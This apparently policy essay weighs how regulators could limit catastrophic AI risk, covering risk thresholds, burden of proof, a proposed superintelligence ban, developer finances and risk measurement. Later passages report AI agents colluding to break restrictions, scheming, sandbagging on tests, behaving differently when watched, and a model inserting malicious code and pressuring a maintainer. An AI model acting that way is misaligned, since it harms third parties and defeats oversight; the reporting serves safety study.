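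The choice between these limits may matter less than it seems. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25 percent. Even 10 percent spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 1,000 a year, 100 times the illustrative limit for loss of control if that limit is yearly. Anyone who accepts an estimate close to Amodei's must conclude that AI exceeds every limit in the table. People who think the risk is far smaller could still disagree about which limit to use.

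Koessler and colleagues call such limits risk thresholds. In their analysis, a company that sets one in advance will find it harder to decide, once it has a valuable model, that a higher risk is acceptable. Regulators can also state the limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, to avoid being strict about one and careless about the other.

The main difficulty is estimating the risk, especially since a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors each estimate one step of a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent or releasing it, so that nobody can easily manipulate the final figure. For now, they recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which stricter safeguards begin. They want risk thresholds to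 inform decisions but not determine them.

That is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it gives up the main feature of a safe-level standard, because a company could exceed the limit after weighing other considerations. Koessler and colleagues mention that these may include whether a competitor is about to release a similar model.

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, report on a meeting of experts at Oxford who discussed sorting AI systems into tiers, such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", each with its own safeguards. Because measurements are uncertain, the tiers would include safety buffers, wider where the possible error or the danger is greater. If attackers can remove a model's safeguards, as they could in 2025, a very capable model may belong in the unacceptable tier whatever safeguards its developer has added. Caputo and colleagues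 would then forbid its release until the developer has safeguards that attackers cannot defeat.

They also want governments and the public to decide how much risk is acceptable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, offer principles and case studies to governments and companies for setting this limit. If nobody else sets it, companies may leave it vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explicit limit on risk in one company's framework and recommended stating one as a probability and a severity.

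### What the public would accept

Caputo and colleagues suggest surveying the people affected about how much risk they would accept, or inferring it from the risks they already take. But surveys about AI usually measure how likely people think a catastrophe is, or how urgently they want governments to prevent one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for example, measured the audience's perceived risk, confidence and priorities before and after a book talk at Harvard. These measures don't show what people would accept, since two people who both put the risk at 5 percent could disagree about whether to accept it. Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries want to slow the race towards superintelligence. That is evidence that they find the present course too risky, but a regulator could not derive a maximum acceptable risk from it.

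Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development. His own is 2 percent. Häggström says only that his is far above 1 in 10^30 and far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages.

### Adding up the releases

Aaronson's 2 percent applies to AI development as a whole, and Häggström's warning against allowing it for each release rests on a short sum. If each of n releases has an independent chance p of causing extinction, the chance that at least one of them does is

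1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 2 percent, the chance that humanity survives 34 releases is 0.98^34, or 50.3 percent. After 35 it is 49.3 percent, so extinction is more likely than survival. The table shows the total for other levels of risk.

| Risk from each release | After 10 releases | After 35 releases | After 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.035% | 0.1% |

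To keep the total over 35 releases at 2 percent, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

The sum assumes that the releases are independent, which they may not be. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a shared safety method is useless and that the first model relying on it will kill everyone. If the first model is harmless, later models with the same abilities add little risk, and the total stays close to 2 percent. But later models are usually more capable, so a method that worked for the first might fail for the tenth. A regulator therefore cannot assume that later releases add little risk.

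The same arithmetic applies across companies. If ten developers each stay just within a yearly limit of 1 in 100,000, the world faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the risk from all companies collectively, and that the companies' systems might interact in harmful ways nobody foresaw. A limit meant to protect people must therefore cover the combined risk from all models and developers.

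Rocket launches offer a limited precedent for limiting total risk. American regulators used to limit the risks from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast separately, at 30 in a million each. Koessler and colleagues describe how the regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million per launch, roughly the sum of the three. An AI regulator would have to go further and divide one total among rival companies. If the total were 1 in a million a year and companies released 50 major models that year, the risk from each model could average only 1 in 50 million.

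Companies would probably prefer to count only the risk that their model adds to the risk competitors have already created. Koessler and colleagues see a problem with this if the baseline includes models that competitors are expected to release. Each company could then act recklessly because it expects the others to do so, and every model might be judged acceptable while the total risk kept rising.

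### Who has to prove it

In the Benzene case, the burden of proof was on the regulator. *Affirmative safety* proposes placing it on the developers of high-risk AI instead. Regulators would set a limit on the risk of each kind of catastrophe, and developers would have to show that they were within those limits before developing or deploying a system. Operators of nuclear plants already have to prove that their plants are safe, as Behrens and Özcan explain.

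The evidence would include tests of a model's behaviour, an understanding of its internal workings and a record of how its developer trained it. Behavioural tests alone are not enough, because a model might follow instructions only when it predicts that it is being monitored. Regulators would also look at the developer's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

*Affirmative safety* describes a test for this problem. Examiners prepare perhaps 100 models that give identical answers to a set of questions, and secretly train some of them to disobey when unobserved. The developer must pick out the deceptive ones by examining the models' internals. A developer that cannot do this has little basis for saying its own model is honest.

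The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a technology is safe. Before the first nuclear explosion in 1945, physicists considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely, but in their report, dated 1946, they still called further work "highly desirable". Häggström compares this with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on its GPT-4 model. OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that the risks needed more research, and released it anyway. Neither the nuclear test nor the release of GPT-4 led to a catastrophe, but Häggström objects that the people in charge went ahead without knowing that they wouldn't cause one.

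Stevens objected that OSHA's presumption against carcinogens would cost too much for what it achieved. That objection is weaker against a similar presumption for AI if the rule covers only the few most advanced models and a mistake could kill far more people than any workplace chemical. It becomes stronger as the rule extends to ordinary systems, whose developers would have to disprove remote dangers.

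If nobody can show that a model is safe enough, the safe-level standard forbids it, just as it closed the chemical plant that could not afford control D. Häggström thinks AI companies are already in this position. He argues that it is morally impermissible for them to keep building more powerful systems when they have not shown that the risk is small. For any system that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks and can act on its own, the Future of Life Institute would require a mathematical proof that it will never resist being turned off. In 2024 *Affirmative safety* found few examples of formal safety guarantees for advanced AI, so this requirement would probably be a ban for now.

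### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently prohibit any AI system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The bill would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

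The pause and the approval process resemble affirmative safety. The permanent ban is stricter, because a developer could not lift it by proving that a superintelligent system was safe.

The sponsors argue that companies are already losing control of their products. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took almost two weeks to discover. The sponsors add that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, but had taken no meaningful steps to do so. Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking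 in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that the "most likely outcome" of the present path was an existential catastrophe.

Critics say that the bill would ban far more than superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that it would also outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research, so by their own account the bill would ban AI that people already use. The bill's criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

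Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is a weak objection to a safe-level rule, because limits on pesticide residue also apply before anyone falls ill, and it would be too late to regulate after an extinction. The objection about wording is much stronger. An engineer can work out roughly whether a reactor meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, but the phrase "could lead to" has no obvious cutoff, and a prison sentence may depend on it.

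The scope of the ban can change considerably depending on how superintelligence is defined. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition would cover a system that only equalled people, but the one Fortune reports would not.

Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that the dangers are serious but warns that a cabinet-level agency that decides which systems may proceed would be open to political abuse. Any approval process carries some of this risk, and vague criteria make it worse. Requiring officials to publish a limit and give reasons for their decisions would leave them less room to favour their friends.

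ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026), a statement from a technology policy think tank, argues that an American ban would give China an advantage without removing the risk. The sponsors respond that they would seek international agreements and use export controls. Häggström adds that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. But part of ITIF's objection holds, because the risk has to be counted across all developers. A ban in one country removes only that country's contribution, so its citizens are still exposed to the risk from developers elsewhere.

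### When the benefits are also a matter of life and death

ITIF also argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Under Keating's comparable-importance test, higher productivity and lower prices count for little in rich countries. Economic growth in poor countries counts for more, and medical benefits cannot be dismissed.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI halved that number as soon as it arrived, which is a very optimistic assumption, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. That is as many as would be expected from a 0.4 percent chance of extinction. A regulator who insisted on a limit of one in a million would, at the margin, be accepting 30 million deaths from a year's delay to prevent 8,000 expected deaths.

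Somebody defending the limit could argue that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and that a developer who waits only fails to save people from disease. But by Keating's own test, a patient who dies waiting for a cure loses as much as a victim of AI. If the medical benefits were this large and certain, his argument for ignoring them would fail.

So far nobody has shown that the benefits of AI can be measured well enough to weigh against its risks. Caputo and colleagues note how hard it is to predict whether a particular system will help cure cancer. They want benefits to count eventually, but would focus on harm until both are easier to measure. Shipping regulators have tried to account for benefits by calculating how much risk of death society accepts in aviation per unit of benefit, measured by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because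 revenue can miss the value of a scientific discovery. They still think regulators should consider benefits when setting a limit, though a regulator who does so is no longer applying a pure safe-level standard.

It would be fair to put the burden of proof on developers here as well. A company that wants a laxer limit because its model will save lives could present evidence of how many, and explain why a safer system could not save them. The Future of Life Institute claims that controllable, specialised systems could provide almost all the benefits of human-level AI, and gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. AlphaFold is a major contribution to biology, but it does not show that narrow systems could do nearly everything a more general one could. The case for a strict limit depends heavily on how much of what a general system could do is also possible with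 narrow ones.

Another reply is that waiting only postpones the benefits, while extinction would destroy them for ever. This is true for humanity as a whole and for people who live long enough to receive the new treatments, but people who die during the delay would never benefit. On the same optimistic assumption, a five-year pause would result in 150 million more deaths, so it would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1.9 percentage points to save more lives than it lost.

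The reply also justifies only a temporary restriction. The Sanders and Casar bill would lift its pause once the new department had safety rules in place, but it would keep its ban on superintelligence even if researchers found a way to make it safe. While the law lasted, people would go without any cures that only superintelligence could discover. Affirmative safety avoids this problem because it would let a developer go ahead after showing that the risk was below the limit.

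## Feasible reduction of AI risk

Under the feasibility standard, developers could keep building more capable systems if they took every technologically possible precaution that their industry could survive paying for. OSHA's procedure starts with a finding of significant risk. In one survey, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, which would easily qualify if a regulator accepted the estimate. The regulator would then have to work out what developers can do and what they can afford.

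### What developers can already do

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers of large models could take, such as filtering dangerous requests and letting outsiders audit a model before its release. Experts could mark a measure as "not feasible" if they thought the science behind it was too immature. No more than 9 percent did so for any measure. They most often marked identity checks on users of the riskiest models (9 percent), "unlearning" techniques that remove a harmful ability from a trained model (8 percent), and sharing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough (7 percent).

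Depending on the type of risk, 70 to 91 percent of the experts also agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would effectively reduce that risk, and 62 to 87 percent said the same of outside audits.

These results are less reassuring than they look. The reported share of experts who thought a measure feasible seems to include everyone who did not choose "not feasible", even those who answered "I don't know". Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well under a competent regulator. Only 7.9 percent of the experts worked in industry. The survey took place in 2024, when GPT-4o was among the leading models.

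Another difference is that OSHA looks for the lowest exposure that employers could achieve, while the experts in the survey judged whether developers could carry out each measure. Protecting whistleblowers is obviously feasible, and 99 percent of the experts treated it that way, but nobody knows how much it would lower the chance of a catastrophe. A developer could adopt all 27 measures and still leave a large risk.

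*Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends looking for safeguards throughout a system's life, and criticises developers' safety cases for concentrating on tests of the finished model. Aircraft are safe because engineers make careful decisions during design, and test flights are only part of the evidence that they are safe. An AI developer could likewise remove material about weapons from the training data, although there is too much data to catch all of it. It could also reject a design that performs better but hides the model's reasoning. A regulator who looked only at finished models would miss these precautions.

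### What a deadline could produce

Judge Wright allowed OSHA to require technology that no company had yet developed, as long as engineers had conceived of methods that would probably work. Unlearning might pass this test for a narrow danger such as pathogen design. Some experts in the 2024 survey called the techniques too new and worried that users could recover the lost ability, but researchers at least had methods they could improve. A regulator could set a deadline for developers to make them reliable.

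*Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites newer evidence on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, reduced the rate of scheming in tests from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. This is a large improvement, and a regulator could reasonably require other developers to match it. But a 1 percent rate would still mean 10,000 failures in a million similar tasks, and these tests do not measure the probability of a catastrophe.

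No developer has a method that it can show would probably control AI systems far more capable than people. Anthropic warned investors that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. One reason it gave was its growing use of AI to speed up its own research.

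Technology-forcing worked for car emissions partly because engineers could measure the exhaust and try again if a prototype failed. With superintelligence, a failed attempt at control could be irreversible, and a deadline for achieving control might pass without a solution. The regulator would then have to ban the system or accept partial safeguards. A ban is technologically easy, so the decision depends on whether the industry could survive a ban and whether society needs the system.

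### What developers can afford

The table applies OSHA's screening thresholds, 1 percent of revenue and 10 percent of profits, to two leading developers. The quarterly results come from Financial Express's *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

| Company and quarter of 2026 | Revenue | 1% of revenue | Operating result | 10% of operating profit |
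|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second | $11.56bn | $116m | profit of $974m | $97m |
| Anthropic, third | $16.96bn | $170m | loss of $567m | none |
| OpenAI, third | $10bn | $100m | loss of $10.9bn | none |

In the second quarter, a new safety rule costing Anthropic up to $97m would have passed both screens. In the third quarter its revenue rose by 47 percent, but it made a loss, so no rule would have passed the profit screen, however cheap. A main cause of the loss was $5bn of computing capacity secured through expensive short-term commitments, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). If regulators relied on the profit screen, a developer could make safety rules look unaffordable by spending more on growth.

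Net profit would be an even worse guide, because it can fall when investors value a company more highly. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7bn, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* explains that $72.4bn of it was an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value.

OSHA designed its screens for established industries that pay for precautions out of their sales, but AI developers also spend investors' money. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic held $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments in June and raised more than $100bn when it sold shares to the public in November. If a regulator had made Anthropic spend an extra amount equal to a tenth of its computing and infrastructure costs on safety research, the third-quarter bill would have been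 about $1bn, or 6 percent of revenue. That is six times OSHA's revenue screen, but Anthropic could have paid it. However, much of its money is already committed, since it has promised to spend about $895bn, almost all on computing and infrastructure.

OpenAI has less room to absorb the cost of safety rules. It expects to use up $45bn in cash in 2026 and another $40bn in 2027, even if its revenue triples to $105bn as forecast. Dina reports that OpenAI has given investors more time to join a $20bn funding round, and an expensive safety rule might deter some of them. OSHA can accept the failure of individual companies, but losing one of a handful of leading AI developers could seriously reduce competition.

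Delay could cost more than any safeguard. If a rule had kept Anthropic's revenue at its second-quarter level for another three months, the company would have lost $5.4bn in sales, or 32 percent of its third-quarter revenue. But it made an operating profit in the second quarter, so it could probably have survived the delay if it had also postponed buying more computing capacity.

A regulator would therefore do better to skip the screens and ask directly whether the industry could survive a rule. To answer, it would need to know what developers already spend on safety. Financial Express lists Anthropic's computing costs but gives no separate figure for safety, so the regulator would probably have to require companies to report one.

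### Whether society can do without AI

The feasibility standard allows a significant risk because giving up the activity would also do serious harm. That justification may apply to the AI services people use today but not to more capable systems.

Many people and companies use existing AI services. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, 8.5 percent of its weekly users, and more than half of Fortune 500 companies each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites the hope that AI will bring health services to millions of people who live hours from the nearest clinic. By Keating's test of comparable importance, access to medical care counts for much more than writing reports faster.

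Wide use does not make a service indispensable, though. Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was only $41m, and the companies that now depend on its models managed without them then. Suddenly withdrawing the models would still disrupt those companies, and the disruption would get worse as hospitals and businesses reorganise their work around AI. This is a good reason to keep existing services running with better safeguards, but it also means developers can strengthen their case for leniency by making people depend on AI before it is safe.

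Some of the usual arguments for feasibility are much weaker for AI than for factories. Driesen worries about workers who lose their jobs when plants close, but Anthropic has only about 5,300 employees. More people would lose work if its customers or suppliers failed, but a ban on new models would leave existing models available. Keating argues that the workers a safety rule protects are the same ones who would lose their jobs, but an AI catastrophe could kill billions of people who have never worked for a developer. His argument about closing every similarly dangerous industry is also weaker for AI, because very few industries could cause human extinction.

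It is harder still to argue that society cannot do without systems that nobody has built. An employer who asks OSHA to tolerate a risk can at least point to an existing industry. Supporters of more capable AI can argue that patients might die waiting for a cure it could help find, or that people will need it to defend themselves against dangerous systems built by others. If either claim were true, and no safer technology could do the same job, a more capable system might count as indispensable. But both claims are predictions, and the developer should have to provide evidence for them.

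Developers might also argue that they need new models to survive, because their spending plans assume rapid growth. This shows at most that the companies need the models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slowdown in developing advanced models, which suggests he thinks at least some delay is affordable.

The result can depend on how the regulator defines the activity. A ban on more capable models is a precaution that the industry might survive if its activity is selling AI services, but not if its activity is building ever more capable models. Masur and Posner's complaint that regulators can influence the result by redefining an industry is therefore particularly serious for AI.

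### When the best safeguards are not enough

The main weakness of the feasibility standard for catastrophic risks is that it can permit a system even when the remaining risk is very high. Suppose a new system would have a 20 percent chance of causing human extinction without safeguards, and the best available safeguards would reduce this to 5 percent. The standard requires the safeguards and then permits the system, although the expected toll is still 400 million deaths.

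By OSHA's own highest estimate, its chromium limit left individual workers with a risk almost this high over a career, which is hard to defend even for chromium. But deaths from chromium would happen over decades, giving OSHA time to tighten the limit, and most exposed workers would survive.

Waisman's condition that an industry must do more good than harm, even with its remaining risks, would rule out some such systems. But to apply it, the regulator would have to weigh total benefits against total harms, which the feasibility standard was meant to avoid.

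### Draper's filters for human survival

Draper (2016), in *Human Survival, Risk, and Law*, proposes a different solution. He writes about excessive consumption, pollution and population, and does not discuss AI. For significant risks to human survival, he would replace cost-benefit analysis with two filters, depending on whether people can live without the activity:

- If they can, the activity must meet the safe-level standard or stop. His example is a worldwide ban on making CFCs, industrial chemicals for which substitutes exist.
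- If they cannot, it may continue, but only after its risks have come down as far as technology and then cost allow.

Governments would consider welfare and fairness only after this. Draper gives life priority over liberty and property, and thinks that small risks should count as significant if they could add up to a large one. He criticises OSHA's screens for protecting profits and revenue when this could lead to more deaths, and accepts that human survival may require some bankruptcies.

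The filters would probably let many existing AI services continue with better safeguards. A developer that wanted to build superintelligence would have to show either that it was safe or that people could not live without it. In most cases, this avoids the main weakness of the feasibility standard, because a 5 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable for any system people could live without. The weakness would remain if the system were indispensable.

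It is difficult to decide what people can live without. Draper suggests looking at how demand responds to price, since people keep buying necessities when prices rise. But smokers also keep buying cigarettes, and a very poor person may stop buying medicine. Draper admits that perhaps nobody yet knows how to calculate accurately how much of an activity society needs. The test would also be of little use for an AI system that doesn't exist yet, because nobody has had the chance to buy it.

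### Gross disproportion when the harm is extinction

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe "would appear to be infinite", so even a negligible chance of one would seem unacceptable. It suggests that the British ALARP rule eases this problem, because a company could still deploy a system once the cost of further precautions became grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

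The arithmetic suggests otherwise. Let c be the cost of a precaution, r the amount by which it lowers the probability of the harm, L the value of the loss and k the disproportion factor. The company must take the precaution if

c ≤ k × r × L

If L is infinite, the right-hand side is infinite whenever r is above zero. No finite cost could then be disproportionate, so the company would have to keep adding precautions as long as each one helped at all.

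Gross disproportion can be tested only if somebody puts a finite value on the loss. With the earlier value of $80,000 trillion for 8 billion lives and a disproportion factor of 10, a developer might have to spend up to $800m to lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, and up to $800bn to lower it by one in a million. The second figure is close to Anthropic's total spending commitments. Since HSE does not consider whether a particular company can afford a precaution, a developer that could not pay would have to stop.

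ALARP is in principle far stricter than the feasibility standard here, but much of its practical effect depends on who bears the burden of proof. Nobody can measure a risk reduction of one in a billion, so a developer could claim that a further precaution would achieve nothing. But under Edwards, the company has to prove gross disproportion, so this uncertainty should count against the developer.

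HSE's upper limit on risk would matter more than the disproportion test. If the 5 percent chance of extinction were spread over ten years, each person would face a risk of about 1 in 200 a year, which is 50 times the maximum HSE normally tolerates for the public. Unless there were exceptional reasons, the developer would have to reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits. A regulator who applied the disproportion test to AI without this limit would leave out the part of the British system that deals most directly with very large risks.

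In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the "risk owner" decides whether to accept the risk that remains. For an AI model, this could be the developer, which would then accept a risk of death on behalf of everyone else. Habli and colleagues would also require an AI system's benefits and "tolerable residual risk" to be shared fairly among everyone affected, with no group bearing only the risk. A hospital could meet that condition for a diagnostic system that helps the same patients it might harm. The developer of a superintelligent system would have to show how the system would benefit people who had never used AI and did not want to.

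## Whether AI risk can be measured well enough

Regulators need different facts to apply each standard. For a safe level, they need to estimate the risk that remains after precautions and compare it with a limit. To weigh costs against benefits, they need the probability of each harm, a price for it, how much each precaution reduces it, and the cost of the precaution, including any benefits people would lose. For the feasibility standard, they must first find that the risk is significant, and then they mostly need to know what engineers can do and what the industry can afford.

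For AI, facts about engineering and finance are easier to obtain than the probability of a catastrophe, which is an argument for the feasibility standard. The chemical plant with four possible controls shows how much this can matter. Suppose the regulator's estimate of ten deaths a year was wrong, but each control still prevents the same share of deaths.

| True deaths a year without controls | Cost-justified standard | Feasibility standard | Safe-level standard |
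|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No controls | A, B and C | A, B and C |
| 10 | A | A, B and C | All four, so the plant closes |
| 20 | A, B and C | A, B and C | Closure, because even all four leave too much risk |

The regulator requires the same three controls in every row under the feasibility standard, but under the cost-justified standard, doubling the estimate raises the number required from one to three.

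This advantage is smaller when people dispute whether there is a significant risk at all. OSHA lost the Benzene case because it had not shown that workers faced a significant risk. The regulator also needs evidence that a precaution works, or it could make developers spend billions on safeguards that achieve nothing. Without an estimate of the risk that would remain, it cannot tell whether the best available safeguards are good enough.

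### What experts estimate

The table shows estimates reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

| Who made the estimate | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournaments | AI catastrophe by 2030, defined in one tournament as 800 million deaths | 0.01–0.35% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Human extinction from AI this century | About 3% |
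| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, 2025–2030 | 21.5%, or 12% with pragmatic precautions |
| Audience at a Harvard book talk | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median about 50% |

The estimates differ partly because people were asked different questions. The expert panel counted a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, so its estimate of 21.5 percent does not contradict a much lower figure for 800 million deaths. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about the danger, which may have affected its answers.

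Survey answers can also depend on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes surveys in which the median date for advanced AI moved by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about automating labour or about AI that could do most jobs as well as a typical person.

Experts disagree even when the question is clear. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave an 81 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave 30 percent. Forecasters can check predictions of this kind, but nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in the same way.

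Even the lowest estimate in the table might be enough for a finding of significant risk. A catastrophe that killed 800 million people would kill about a tenth of the world's population, so a 0.01 percent chance of one by 2030 gives an average person a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in it, which is more than one in a million a year. A sceptic can reply that the 0.01 percent figure is only an opinion, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes its own percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

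### Modelling one attack at a time

Instead of asking for the probability of a catastrophe, researchers can divide a danger into parts and estimate each one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do this for nine kinds of cyberattack. They calculate

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

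Experts estimate each factor for attackers without AI, then again for attackers who have a model that can solve test problems of a given difficulty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement to fill gaps in its data.

An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), provides a figure for one factor. In it, a cybercrime group has a 25 percent chance of successfully developing and deploying malware without AI. Experts thought the models of early 2025 might raise this by 5 to 10 percent. If those are percentage points, the chance becomes 30 to 35 percent. If 100 groups each made ten attempts a year, and each success did $200,000 of damage, the expected annual damage would rise from $50m (100 × 10 × 0.25 × $200,000) to between $60m and $70m.

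AI may raise the other factors too. If it raised all four by 20 percent, the expected damage would roughly double (1.2⁴ = 2.07). Errors multiply in the same way, so if every estimate were twice the true value, the estimated damage would be 16 times the true value.

Murray and colleagues found that the best AI models of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. They also compared estimates from nine human experts with estimates from instances of an AI model playing different specialists. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, the two groups' estimates of the increase could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts find where they disagree.

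That is a reasonable use for such a model, and it already helps a regulator decide which precautions to examine. A cost-benefit analyst would need more reliable numbers. If the estimates were off by a factor of ten, a safeguard that seemed to prevent $50m of damage might prevent only $5m.

Biological risk is harder to model. Raman and colleagues suggest that researchers usually rely on "uplift" studies because they lack reliable estimates for rare, extreme events. An uplift study measures how much a model improves people's ability to do something dangerous. If a study showed that novices succeeded twice as often at a laboratory task with a model's help, a regulator would still not know how many people would attempt an attack, how many would obtain the materials, or how many victims there would be.

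There is no historical record of loss of control. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* concludes that researchers may have to rely on expert judgement for such risks, but have hardly studied how well this works for advanced AI.

### Why developers measure abilities instead

Most leading developers avoid these problems by using capability thresholds. A developer tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a weapon, and adds stricter safeguards if it can. Developers can run these tests before release, without estimating how many terrorists exist or what they might do.

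The disadvantage of capability thresholds is that two models with the same abilities cross the same threshold but can pose very different risks. One might be available only to a few laboratories that the developer has checked, while anyone can download the other and remove its safeguards. The risks also depend on how many people want to misuse the models and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

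Murray and colleagues add that a developer who has not measured a risk cannot say how much its safeguards reduce that risk, or whether they are sufficient. A capability threshold therefore cannot replace the risk estimate needed for a safe-level standard or the figures needed for a cost-benefit analysis. It is more useful under the feasibility standard, where it could provide a rough finding that a risk is significant, and the regulator could then require every feasible safeguard.

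*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers often leave out a safety margin when they apply these thresholds. They may then treat a model just below the threshold as safe, even though asking the questions differently might have put it above. Developers also tend to judge each risk separately and seldom explain how they decide whether the combined risk is acceptable.

### Why tests can understate the risk

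A model that passes every test may still fail dangerously in use. If a model fails dangerously in 1 percent of independent tests, it still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 in a row (0.99^300 = 0.049). To rule out a failure rate above one in a million with 95 percent confidence, a developer would need about three million tests without a dangerous failure. The tests would also have to resemble the situations in which people later use the model.

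Testers often give a model less time and computing power than a determined attacker would. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let Anthropic's Mythos Preview model process up to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) on each simulated cyberattack. The model was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's 2026 risk report says its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, for example to improve its chances of being released.

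An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows how hard test results can be to interpret. During a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off, so that rate does not apply to ordinary use.

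In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report that AISI released in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often continued the attack in situations where it said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm real people. A developer therefore cannot learn how a model will act just by asking it.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 0.3 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to mention in their reasoning that their conduct might be under test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or better at recognising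 tests.

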